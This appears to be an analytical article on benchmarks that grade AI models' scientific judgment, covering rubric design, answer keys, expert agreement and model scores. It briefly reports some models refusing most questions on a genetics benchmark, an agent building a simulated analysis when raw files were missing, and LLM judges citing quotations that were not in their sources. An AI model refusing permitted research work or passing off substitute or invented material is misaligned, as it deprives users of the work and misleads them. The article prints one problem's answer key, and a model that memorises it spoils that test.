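Several features of the data can mislead the agent. Some samples appear to have the disease-causing deletion because a similar stretch of DNA produces the same signal. Only some people on the partner list have been tested, and they are not typical of the rest, so averaging their results gives a biased estimate for the whole list. The test also detects the deletion less reliably in people of African ancestry, which the agent will miss if it calculates one detection rate for everyone.

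A hypothetical example shows how much the last mistake can matter. Suppose 10% of a group are carriers and the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects 90% of carriers, then out of every 100 people, 1 is a missed carrier and 90 are not carriers, so someone with a negative result has a 1.1% chance (1 in 91) of being a carrier. If the test detects only 60%, the chance is 4.3% (4 in 94). Using the 90% rate when the 60% rate is correct makes the risk look about a quarter of its true size.

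In the DRX1 problem, the correct answers are 3.96% for the remaining carrier risk and 0.277% for the risk of an affected pregnancy. The pregnancy risk is the remaining carrier risk multiplied by the share of carriers on the partner list and by one quarter, so an error in either of those figures makes the pregnancy risk wrong too. The agent has to report five numbers and passes only if all of them are close enough.

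### Why a right number is informative here

Li and Ho designed GeneBench-Pro to accept sensible variations in method and reject plausible mistakes, so that an agent can't easily reach a right answer by accident. To check this, they redo each problem's analysis with a deliberate mistake, such as using only the tested partners, and confirm that the result falls clearly outside the accepted range.

The answer key is the result that a correct analysis of these particular data gives. This differs from the value the designers wrote into the simulation, because random variation in a finite sample prevents even a perfect analysis from recovering that value exactly.

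Each problem has between 3 and 13 points (median 6) at which a plausible wrong choice changes the answer. An agent that chose correctly 81% of the time, independently at each of six points, would pass about 28% of the time, so an agent can do a lot of competent work and still have a low pass rate. A pass is also much more informative than a failure, because a failure could come from one wrong decision or from getting all of them wrong. Li and Ho are considering partial credit for this reason.

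The argument depends on each problem having only one defensible answer, and outside experts found that this was not always the case. Eleven experts reviewed 84 problems, two of which had to be withdrawn. In one problem about ancestry, a reviewer pointed out a reasonable method that would have been marked wrong, and Li and Ho changed the marking to accept it. In another, the reference solution implemented a standard method for estimating genetic correlation incorrectly, so a correct analysis could have been marked wrong. Li and Ho fixed these faults, but 47 of the 129 problems have had no outside review and could contain similar ones.

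Passing also doesn't prove that an agent used the data. Zhang and Li tested this by editing four of the ten public problems. Unlike SciResearch-Eval, GeneBench-Pro has no controls. Every problem contains at least three traps, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can leave a clean dataset alone. An agent that discards good data may get a wrong number and fail, but its score wouldn't distinguish excessive suspicion from other mistakes.

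### Seeing a problem and acting on it

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of GeneBench-Pro attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and 31.5% in a more expensive "Pro" mode. GPT-5.5 passed 12.0% and GPT-5.2 passed 4.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model from another company, at 16.0%. OpenAI suggested then that models might saturate the benchmark by the end of the year, but by September the top score had risen only to 37.1%, for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That announcement gives GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable. It leaves out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions, so the benchmark can't compare the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

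Sol failed all of its roughly ten attempts on 45.7% of the problems. If it had the same 28.7% chance of passing on every attempt at every problem, only about 3% of problems would have gone unsolved. Sol must therefore be making the same kinds of mistake repeatedly on particular problems rather than failing at random.

Li and Ho read a selection of the models' explanations and concluded that the main weakness is failing to act on warning signs the models notice. A model sees a warning sign, treats it as a minor data-cleaning issue, and continues with a statistical method that the sign should have ruled out. By their account, stronger models notice about as much as weaker ones but more often change the analysis in response.

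In one example, a drug's effect depends on the patient's genes, and a blood measurement influences when patients start taking it. Patients who start early therefore differ from those who start late. GPT-5.5 accounted for when patients started treatment but not for how the blood measurement influenced that timing. GPT-5.6 Sol excluded 818 patients who were already taking the drug and weighted the others by how likely they were to start treatment given their latest blood measurement. This makes the treated and untreated patients more comparable.

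In another problem, six fragments of a protein are used to measure how much of it is present, but two respond to a gene variant differently from the other four. Both models discarded four faulty calibration runs and corrected for differences between laboratory plates. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol checked each fragment's response and left out the two that differed.

The second example fits the explanation less well than it first appears to. The published extract from GPT-5.5's reasoning doesn't mention any disagreement between the fragments, so GPT-5.5 may never have looked for one. Lex Flagel, a reviewer from the genetics company Gencove, also had the impression that agents mostly failed on discrepancies in the data and "aren't cautious enough about data issues". We can't tell from a pass rate how often agents fail because they don't notice a discrepancy and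 how often because they notice it but don't act on it.

SciResearch-Eval measures separately whether a model identifies a fault and whether its ranges contain the true value. At its default setting, Opus named the missing physics in only about a third of attempts, and even then its ranges missed the true value almost a quarter of the time. With a faulty simulator, Astra's ranges contained the true value 94% of the time, but it passed only 37.1% of the genetics problems in GeneBench-Pro. These results suggest that handling one serious fault is very different from handling six smaller ones in a row, though the scoring also differs because GeneBench-Pro gives no credit for an honest statement of uncertainty.

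### Wrong files, wrong settings and unsound plans

*BioAgent Bench* (2026) tests caution more simply, by adding misleading files to ordinary bioinformatics tasks and checking whether the agent leaves them out. For example, a task on viruses comes with the reference genome of a beluga whale, and one on Alzheimer's disease in mice comes with a table of scrambled gene names and random statistics. An agent that used such a file would clearly not be paying attention. But these files are much easier to recognise than a confound, because the agent can ignore a whale genome, while a confound is part of the data it has to use.

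*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday analysis. It gives agents raw sequencing data from disease surveillance, and they have to work out which analysis the situation calls for. Its 100 tasks are marked automatically. Across 3,962 attempts by 16 combinations of language model and agent software, the best combination passed only about half. Agents often ran the right overall procedure but made wrong choices within it, such as which reference genome to compare with, which samples to filter out and how to put measurements on a common scale.

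This resembles the pattern in GeneBench-Pro, where models rarely struggle because they don't know the standard method. How much of this pattern reflects bad judgment depends on whether graders accept other thresholds that are equally defensible.

All these tests give the agent existing data, but it is much cheaper to catch a flaw before anyone runs the experiment. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can do this, using 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A model reads the hypothesis and the planned experiments, without the results, and judges whether the experiments could test the hypothesis. A plan can be sound even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. The labels come from the conference's reviewers, who in effect rated 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound. A model that called every proposal sound would be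 right 58% of the time, so scores on the full set have to be compared with 58% instead of 50%.

SoundnessBench removes results and hints of acceptance, and keeps the original wording where possible. The harder problem is that the reviewers had read the whole paper. A reviewer who sees a convincing result may be more forgiving of the design, and one who sees a disappointing result may look harder for faults. The model would then lose marks for failing to predict a judgment that depended partly on information it never saw. SoundnessBench acknowledges this mismatch and has experts label some proposals directly. Planting a flaw in each proposal would give a more certain answer key, as it does in SciResearch-Eval and GeneBench-Pro, but SoundnessBench has the advantage of using flaws that researchers actually made.

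## How do rubrics grade the interpretation of ambiguous evidence?

GeneBench-Pro and SciResearch-Eval can score answers exactly because their designers know the true values. Much scientific interpretation, such as deciding whether promising results in cells justify a trial in patients, has no true value to check an answer against. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that "there's no right answer" to a request like designing the best possible experiment, and that a proposed answer is very hard to verify. Jiao co-authored LifeSciBench, in which experts specify in advance what a good answer should contain.

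*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, contains 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks read like requests to a knowledgeable colleague, and more than half come with files such as gel images, DNA sequences or tables of results. A model can search the internet but gives only one answer and can't ask for clarification.

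Each task has its own rubric, with about 25 criteria on average. An automated grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, adds up the points and divides by the maximum. Liu and colleagues report the average score and the pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model earns at least 70% of the points. Even with a perfectly reliable grader, the result depends on which criteria the experts chose and how many points they gave each one.

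### Adding up one rubric

In one task, the model receives measurements of gene activity from many small spots across a slice of tissue from a patient with cervical cancer. It must sort the spots into four groups, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targeted therapies. Each therapy recognises a particular protein on the surface of cells, so a good target is common in the tumour and rare elsewhere.

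Liu and colleagues print criteria worth 76 points: 30 for the groups of cells, 21 for potential targets and 25 for the treatment recommendation. They print detailed figures for only one target, a protein called F3, so the full rubric probably has more criteria. On the printed criteria, an answer needs 54 points to pass. The table shows what four imaginary answers would earn, assuming each gets the groups of cells right.

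| Answer | Points | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every target and figure correctly, but recommends nothing | 51 | 67% | Fail |
| Names and recommends only the target NECTIN4, with a suitable drug and the relevant caveats | 47 | 62% | Fail |
| Does the same for two targets, NECTIN4 and HER3 | 61 | 80% | Pass |
| Gives every target and figure, and picks NECTIN4 and HER3, but names no drugs and gives no caveats | 61 | 80% | Pass |

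The first answer arguably deserves to fail, because the request was for a recommendation. The second is harder to fault. The prompt allows a single recommendation, but an answer that lists no other candidates can't reach 70%. The last two get the same score, although one warns that its proposed drug is not yet standard treatment for this cancer and the other gives no warning.

The points for F3 show how a rubric can reward reporting a number without interpreting it. According to the rubric, F3 is present in 90–100% of tumour spots and 80–90% of the others, with an odds ratio of 11 to 13. Its specificity, the share of non-tumour spots without F3, is only 12–16%. A drug that attacked every spot with F3 would therefore also hit most of the non-tumour tissue, even though the odds ratio seems to indicate a strong preference for the tumour. For example, the odds ratio would be about 12 if F3 were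 present in 98.7% of tumour spots and 86% of the others.

An answer earns six points for reporting these four figures and three more for calling F3 a potential target. F3 is a reasonable candidate, since regulators have already approved tisotumab vedotin, a drug that targets it, for cervical cancer. But none of the printed criteria rewards discussing the problem, and a model that considered the figures and rejected F3 would lose three points.

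Liu and colleagues allow rubrics to deduct points, but the printed criteria for this one include no deductions. An answer that names all five proteins as potential targets earns 15 points, and it loses no points for also naming a sixth that makes no sense. Long answers therefore have an advantage. OpenAI gives the effect of verbosity as one reason GeneBench-Pro compares answers with known values instead of using a rubric.

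Another three points go to answers that say checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack a tumour, may not work well because the sample has no distinct group of immune cells. This is a good inference from the data, but the prompt didn't ask about these drugs. Task reviewers were supposed to remove criteria that the question hadn't asked for, so that models wouldn't have to guess what the rubric contains. But OpenAI also says that an answer may be incomplete if it fails to volunteer an important biological point. These two aims are hard to satisfy together, because good judgment often means raising points the question didn't ask for.

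### Stronger at explaining than at calculating

OpenAI tested five models when it released LifeSciBench in June 2026. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, did best, with a mean score of 57.6% and a pass rate of 36.1%. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and Grok 4.3 13.0%. Of the 750 tasks, 171 were not passed by any model.

| Pass rate | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
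|---|---|---|
| Communicating findings (9 tasks) | 56.3% | 71.1% |
| Relating laboratory evidence to patients | 36.8% | 57.7% |
| Tasks with text only | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| Tasks with files or links | 21.9% | 28.1% |

GPT-Rosalind did worse on design (30.7%) and analysis (30.3%), and much worse when the answer was a number (14.8%). It scored 44.8% on tasks that called for handling uncertainty and caveats, while GPT-5.5 scored 29.3%. OpenAI concludes that models are most useful when the evidence is clearly bounded and the task calls for structured judgment.

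The rubrics may explain part of this pattern. Many different explanations of a mechanism can meet a criterion, but a small calculation error puts a number outside the accepted range. OpenAI acknowledges that the marking may be stricter for exact answers, but notes that laboratories often need them, for instance when they order a DNA sequence.

The fall from 45.1% to 28.1% when a task includes files or links is worrying for a test of interpretation, because the evidence is often in those files. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the ones with files may be harder for other reasons. A fairer test would give a model the same task twice, once with the raw file and once with an accurate written description of its contents. GPT-Rosalind led GPT-5.5 by 15 percentage points on text-only tasks but by only 6 on tasks with files or links, so most of its advantage was in reasoning about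 evidence already put into words.

Scores for later models are difficult to compare with these. AnotherWrapper's *Lifescibench Leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 60.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.9%, but doesn't specify whether these are mean scores or pass rates. The improvement over GPT-Rosalind could therefore be small (from a mean score of 57.6%) or large (from a pass rate of 36.1%).

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, scored 61.3% on tasks from practising scientists, up from 44.0% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The article doesn't name the benchmark. If it is LifeSciBench, these scores are probably pass rates, since the original GPT-Rosalind already had a mean score well above 44%.

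### Five points for the right conclusion

Each LifeSciBench task requires a single written answer. In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) use rubrics to grade longer work, in which an agent inspects experimental data, chooses and runs an analysis, and submits files and a report. They received 647 candidate tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and kept the 98 that passed all their checks. The data come from published papers or from experts' own projects.

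The rubric for one of these tasks shows how the points are distributed over a whole analysis. Ruthenium oxides are catalysts for splitting water in acid, but some forms fail much sooner than others. One sample in the data lasted 64 seconds and another lasted 549 hours. The agent has to choose the best of five explanations:

- The ruthenium dissolves.
- Its oxidation state changes.
- Water and protons affect the interior of the catalyst.
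- The surface where the reaction happens is unstable.
- Processes in the interior and at the surface act together.

The last explanation is the reference answer, and choosing it earns 5 points out of 100. Confirming that 117 data files are uncorrupted also earns 5. Reproducing specified numbers from the data earns 30. An agent gets 2 points for giving a reason from the data against each of the other four explanations, and 2 for saying that its choice is only the best of the five offered. An agent that chose the wrong explanation and did everything else correctly would lose 5 points for its choice and probably 2 for its reasons, for a score of 93.

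Giving the conclusion so few points is defensible, because an agent guessing among the five options would be right a fifth of the time. But most of the remaining points reward bookkeeping and calculation rather than comparing explanations. The main criterion for that comparison is worth 10 points and requires a table listing the evidence for and against each explanation, the unresolved issues and a verdict. An agent could meet this criterion as written by filling in every cell, even with poor arguments.

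The rubric also limits how an agent can express doubt. It does not accept the answer that all the explanations are possible. An agent may report that the data are too poor for a comparison, but only if it identifies the precise fault. These rules prevent an agent from avoiding the decision, but a scientist with sound reasons to think two explanations equally plausible would also lose points.

Most criteria in these rubrics are scored separately, so an answer can earn points for noticing a problem and more points for a conclusion that ignores it. One rule in this rubric prevents that. If an agent's own check finds that the data are faulty and the agent chooses an explanation anyway, it gets nothing for the 20-point data check and at most 2 points for its conclusion.

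Zhang and colleagues tested 13 combinations of a language model and the agent software that runs it. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex averaged 57.38 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 57.31. The difference is far too small to matter, especially as the grader was also GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The choice of software made a much larger difference to some models, so a score from this benchmark describes a model together with its software. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47.0 in Claude Code and 32.9 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 in Claude Code and 37.6 in Codex.

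Zhang and colleagues also describe individual failures. In a task on proteins from human and microbial samples, an agent found that the raw instrument files were missing. It then built a simulated analysis from reference sequences and annotation tables, which couldn't show how much of each protein was in the samples.

In a chemistry simulation, another agent changed the settings that control numerical accuracy and got nearly identical results each time. That could mean the calculation was already accurate, or that the settings had no effect. The agent confirmed that the runs had finished, but its checks didn't establish which explanation was correct.

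Zhang and colleagues conclude from cases like these that agents tend to check whether code runs and files exist more than whether the results make scientific sense. Their ruthenium rubric gives a lot of credit for the same kind of checking. An agent trained to score well on such rubrics might improve mostly at producing complete sets of files.

### Reading gels, plates and instruments

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI says that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks may miss if they use only figures chosen for scientific papers. Sina reports that OpenAI drew the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The tasks include images of gels,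 plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. A model has to read the data correctly, find errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

At a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available credit and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%. OpenAI cautions that the improvement doesn't mean models can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. Models still have trouble interpreting images, checking controls and applying the context of an experiment.

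Two of Astra's errors show why it helps to grade observation and interpretation separately. In one task, Astra had to choose a bacterial colony using a test that shows pieces of DNA as bands on a gel. It correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but mixed up what they meant, so it chose the wrong colony. A rubric can give credit for distinguishing the patterns, although a laboratory that followed Astra's advice would have grown the wrong bacteria.

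In the other task, Astra had to count colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted some empty positions as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. These errors partly cancel out. If there had been equally many of each, the total would have been correct, and a marker who checked only the total would have missed both.

Sina also describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, a benchmark that connects models to automated laboratories and scores what they achieve instead of what they write. In 20 runs, the equipment began to dispense the wrong amounts of liquid without warning, and the models got back to their target in 12 of them.

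In one such run, Claude repeated an earlier recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept combining data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed a similar inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered. Both models would earn a rubric point for noticing the inconsistency, and Claude alone would earn a second point for explaining it correctly. Only measuring the final result, though, shows how much time Claude lost by not acting fully on its conclusion.

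### Scoring how evidence changes a belief

Another way to grade interpretation is to ask a model how likely a hypothesis is, show it more evidence and see how its answer changes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) does this with EDB-Bio, a dataset of 96,000 cases from three areas of biology: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

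A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 related results, such as the effects of the same drug on other cells, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. A real experiment, which the model doesn't see, tested the hypothesis directly. Its result is used as the correct answer, so nobody has to decide which interpretation an expert would prefer.

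The main measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are true by design, so assigning 50% to every hypothesis gives a score of 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than 0.25.

However, both models could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones. Given one true hypothesis and one false one, Opus would rate the true one higher about 75% of the time, and Sol about 74%. Their probabilities were too low overall. Suppose half the hypotheses are true, and a model gives each true one a 30% chance and each false one 10%. It ranks them perfectly, but its Brier score is (0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or 0.25, the same as saying 50% every time.

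Low probabilities may partly reflect a sensible assumption that most proposed effects are absent. This assumption makes a model look underconfident because Igoe and colleagues deliberately balanced supported and unsupported results, which were uneven in the original data. When models were prompted to start from 50%, their probabilities became somewhat more accurate, but they got worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

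A second measure depends much less on the starting point. It compares how far a model shifts its probability estimates after each new result with how far it should have, judging by how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Shifts are measured in odds on a logarithmic scale. For example, a model that moves from 50% to 80% has gone from even odds to 4 to 1. If its shifts are typically twice as large as they should be, it should have moved only to 2 to 1, or 67%. Every model that Igoe and colleagues tested overreacted to new evidence, including Opus and Sol. An untrained version of Qwen3, an open model, made changes about eight times too large when it answered without reasoning first.

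The models also misjudged which evidence was relevant. In the drug data, all of them gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work the same way, at least compared with an expert ranking. Opus preferred broad summaries of a drug's effects across the genome to specific measurements. LifeSciBench's rubrics could easily miss this kind of error, because a model can mention every relevant result and still weigh them wrongly.

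Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities, and called the trained versions Ibis0. The best forecaster among them had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked true hypotheses above false ones 82% of the time. Another version forecast less accurately but agreed more closely with the experts about which evidence was relevant, so a rubric based on the experts' ranking would have given it a higher score. The experts may still be right about relevance in general, but their ranking was not the best guide to these results.

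Better probabilities can also help with choosing experiments. Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to calculate expected information gain, and the first experiments they chose this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those frontier models chose when simply asked. But they also measured the information with a version of Ibis0, which may favour choices made with Ibis0's help. The advantage over Opus was slight when measured by how quickly each method approached the right answer. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when it was simply asked to choose an experiment.

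The training only partly carried over to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues trained a version on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities were still roughly calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

EDB-Bio also covers only part of interpretation. The evidence comes in short standard summaries, and every hypothesis is either supported or not. A model doesn't have to find the evidence, inspect raw data for faults or explain what a result means for a project.

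### Agreement and uncertainty

Rubrics can cover these other parts, but only for questions their writers can agree on. For a task with no verifiable answer, LifeSciBench requires 90% agreement among reviewers. Even the most widely accepted interpretation in the red-card study reached only 78%, so it would have missed that threshold.

LifeSciBench can still include uncertain evidence, because experts can agree that evidence is inconclusive and a rubric can reward a model for saying so. A reviewer quoted by OpenAI praised a task that has one correct core interpretation but separates better answers by "how carefully they bound the uncertainty". The threshold tends to remove cases in which some experts would act on the evidence and others would wait for more. A rubric could include such cases by accepting either decision and giving points for the reasons, much as BLADE accepts several analyses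 of the same data. Getting experts to agree on which reasons are good would be difficult.

Even when a benchmark tests decisions, they may count for little in the total score. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems based on published drug research. GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit overall and 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules from drawings, but only about half the credit for choosing compounds and for predicting their properties. The high total suggests that these last two parts carry well under half of the credit, although choosing compounds is the part of the test closest to deciding what a laboratory should do next.

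Separate marks at least make this weakness visible. Unlike GeneBench-Pro, LifeSciBench also gives credit for the correct parts of an answer. GPT-Rosalind passed fewer than 20% of its attempts on 109 tasks but still earned at least half of the points on average. A scientist might find some of those answers useful as a starting point, though they were not good enough to rely on.

Scores on individual criteria also help to identify where a model has improved, which an overall pass rate cannot do. GPT-Rosalind scored 8.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria about explaining mechanisms, 7.9 points higher on designing experiments and 7.8 points higher on criticising or validating work. It scored only 0.1 points higher on criteria that required an exact output, such as a DNA construct.

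Because a rubric states what earns each point, people who disagree with the weights can change them and recalculate the scores. In the cervical cancer task, for example, they could make a recommendation and a caveat compulsory, deduct points for each unsuitable target, and check whether the same models still scored highest. This requires the designers to publish the rubrics and the marks for each criterion. Zhang and colleagues have published one complete rubric out of 98, and Liu and colleagues say that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit what they can release.

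## Do experts and automated graders agree on what good judgment is?

Few questions of judgment would meet LifeSciBench's requirement that 90% of reviewers agree. BLADE's experts agreed with 75% to 80% of one another's analysis decisions. When expert opinions are the answer key, a model's score can't be more precise than those opinions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to test whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, but the experts they recruited hardly agreed at all.

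### From 53% agreement to 77%

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored each one from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

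Before the discussions, two researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher whose preference was being checked reported strong confidence. Discussion therefore didn't increase overall agreement. It seems to have helped only when that researcher was strongly confident, and there were just 65 such comparisons.

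Recordings of the discussions suggest why. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

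For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a strongly confident researcher had scored the two at least two points apart, and they used no proposal in more than ten pairs. In each of the 92 remaining pairs, that researcher's preference was the correct answer. One researcher supplied 38 of these answers.

### What the human figure means

In 74 of the pairs, the two proposals answer different questions, so there is often no second researcher who scored both. Baig and colleagues simulate one by randomly picking, for each proposal, a score from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the person behind the answer key. The higher-scoring proposal matches the answer key's choice 77% of the time.

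The estimate leaves out seven pairs in which the simulated scores tied. Counting ties as half right, as the benchmark does when a model gives exactly even odds, would lower it to about 75%. But combining scores from two people adds noise, because some mark more generously than others. The summary by Baig and colleagues reports 83% agreement in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

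Even with 77% agreement between experts, a perfect judge would not get full marks. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% implies that q is about 87%. A model that always chose the better proposal would then score only 87%, because 13% of the answers in the key would be wrong.

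The same formula shows why the filtering was necessary. With 53% agreement, q is about 62%, so a perfect judge would score about 62% and random guessing would score 50%. Telling them apart would take many pairs. However, the filtered benchmark covers only cases in which somebody felt sure.

The calculation also assumes that one proposal is objectively better. If researchers just value different things, the score measures how closely a model matches the preferences of a few people, especially one researcher.

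### Models close to guessing

Of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 matched the key most often, at 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro least often, at 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so nearly all of these results are compatible with guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best of them would have done at least as well as Fable about half the time.

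Some evidence suggests that Fable wasn't guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and it was right on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But those figures imply that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is well below chance.

The instructions probably explain this. Under their rubric, the researchers were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. The models were given the same rubric, but their explanations still relied on the question in 42% of the same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The models lost marks for not applying the researchers' standard, though preferring a proposal that answers the question is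 hardly bad judgment in itself.

Models that did well on general tests of AI agents didn't always do well on TASTE. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on those tests, yet scored only 51% and 48% on TASTE.

Opus 5 did much better on TasteVal than on TASTE. Jaffe and Sherburn found it roughly level with the best human attempts on TasteVal, where a model can try an idea and see whether the score improves. In TASTE, a model has to predict which of two untested plans a particular group of people will prefer.

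### Giving credit to a divided panel

TASTE removes most of the cases that divide experts, but the script concordance test, an older method from medical education, deliberately keeps them. Each question gives a description of a patient, a possible diagnosis and a new finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely". A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions. An answer's score is the number of panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

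| Answer | Experts who chose it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely | 6 | 1 |
| No change | 3 | 0.5 |
| Much less likely | 1 | 0.17 |
| More likely, or much more likely | 0 | 0 |

The ten experts would average 0.77 on this question. To get full marks on a whole test, a candidate has to side with the largest group of experts on every question, which a typical expert doesn't do. A candidate's score therefore means little until we compare it with the panel's average.

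In *Threats to Validity in the Use and Interpretation of Script Concordance Test Scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) argued that this way of scoring is logically inconsistent. If five experts think a finding makes the diagnosis more likely and four think it makes it less likely, the two contradictory answers earn 1 and 0.8 points. Lineberry and colleagues also objected that studies of the test's reliability had neglected the error introduced by the choice of panel. Candidates can also raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale. In the table, someone who answers "no change" without reading the case gets half a point.

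Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin (2013) replied in *Scoring the Script Concordance Test* that competent doctors interpret ambiguous findings differently, and that a test of reasoning under uncertainty should reflect this. Designers can also drop questions that split the panel in opposite directions, and include enough questions with answers at the ends of the scale that test-takers don't gain by staying in the middle.

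These repairs deal with the worst cases, but the scoring still can't distinguish a defensible minority view from a mistake. Some disagreements in TASTE arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, and this scheme would give the misreading partial credit. Asking panel members for their reasons and removing answers that rest on an error would help more than adjusting the formula.

*Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) also gave the test to language models, using 750 questions. OpenAI's o3 did best, with about 68% of the available points. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior doctors. They also chose the ends of the scale too often. Because the scoring favours the middle, part of the gap may come from how the models express confidence rather than from misunderstanding the cases.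 These models are now more than a year old.

### Correcting for lucky agreement

A percentage of agreement can look impressive when it's mostly luck. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers at random. They will agree 82% of the time, because both pass an answer 81% of the time and both fail it 1% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

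Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two graders agreed 85% of the time, their kappa would be only 0.17. For TASTE, where chance agreement is about 50%, human agreement of 77% gives a kappa of 0.54.

Cohen's kappa is meant for two fixed graders who sort every answer into categories. Fleiss' kappa covers larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it treats a one-point disagreement as less serious than a four-point one. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory tests of ability and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. In a case like TASTE, kappa and alpha are close enough to suggest that human agreement is below even the lower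 threshold.

Caban examined 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) report no agreement statistic corrected for chance. He chose the papers partly to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this share is not an estimate for the whole field. Several of the 26 mark answers with a fixed rule and have no second grader to compare. Caban objects that nobody has shown that the rule's verdicts in these papers match a person's.

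His survey also tests LLM judges, because three language models classified all 55 papers independently of Caban. The four raters reached an alpha of 0.83 on which statistic each paper reported, which is printed in the paper. Alpha fell to 0.54 on whether the statistic suited the way the paper collected its ratings, which requires judgment. Of the quotations the models gave to support their classifications, 8% to 10% did not appear in the paper.

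Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. In one comparison that Caban cites, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.57, and a panel of three language models reached 0.43.

### Three judges of the same work

*K-Bench* shows in detail how newer LLM judges differ. K-Dense, a company that runs an AI agent for scientists, took the opening messages of 178 real user sessions, with any attached files, and gave them to nine models, for a total of 1,602 runs. Many of the requests are vague and none has a reference answer, so the scores depend entirely on the judges.

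GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max scored every run without being told which model had produced it. They read a log of the agent's work and opened the files it had created, then gave marks from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including scientific accuracy, reasoning, communication and honesty, plus an overall mark. An 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

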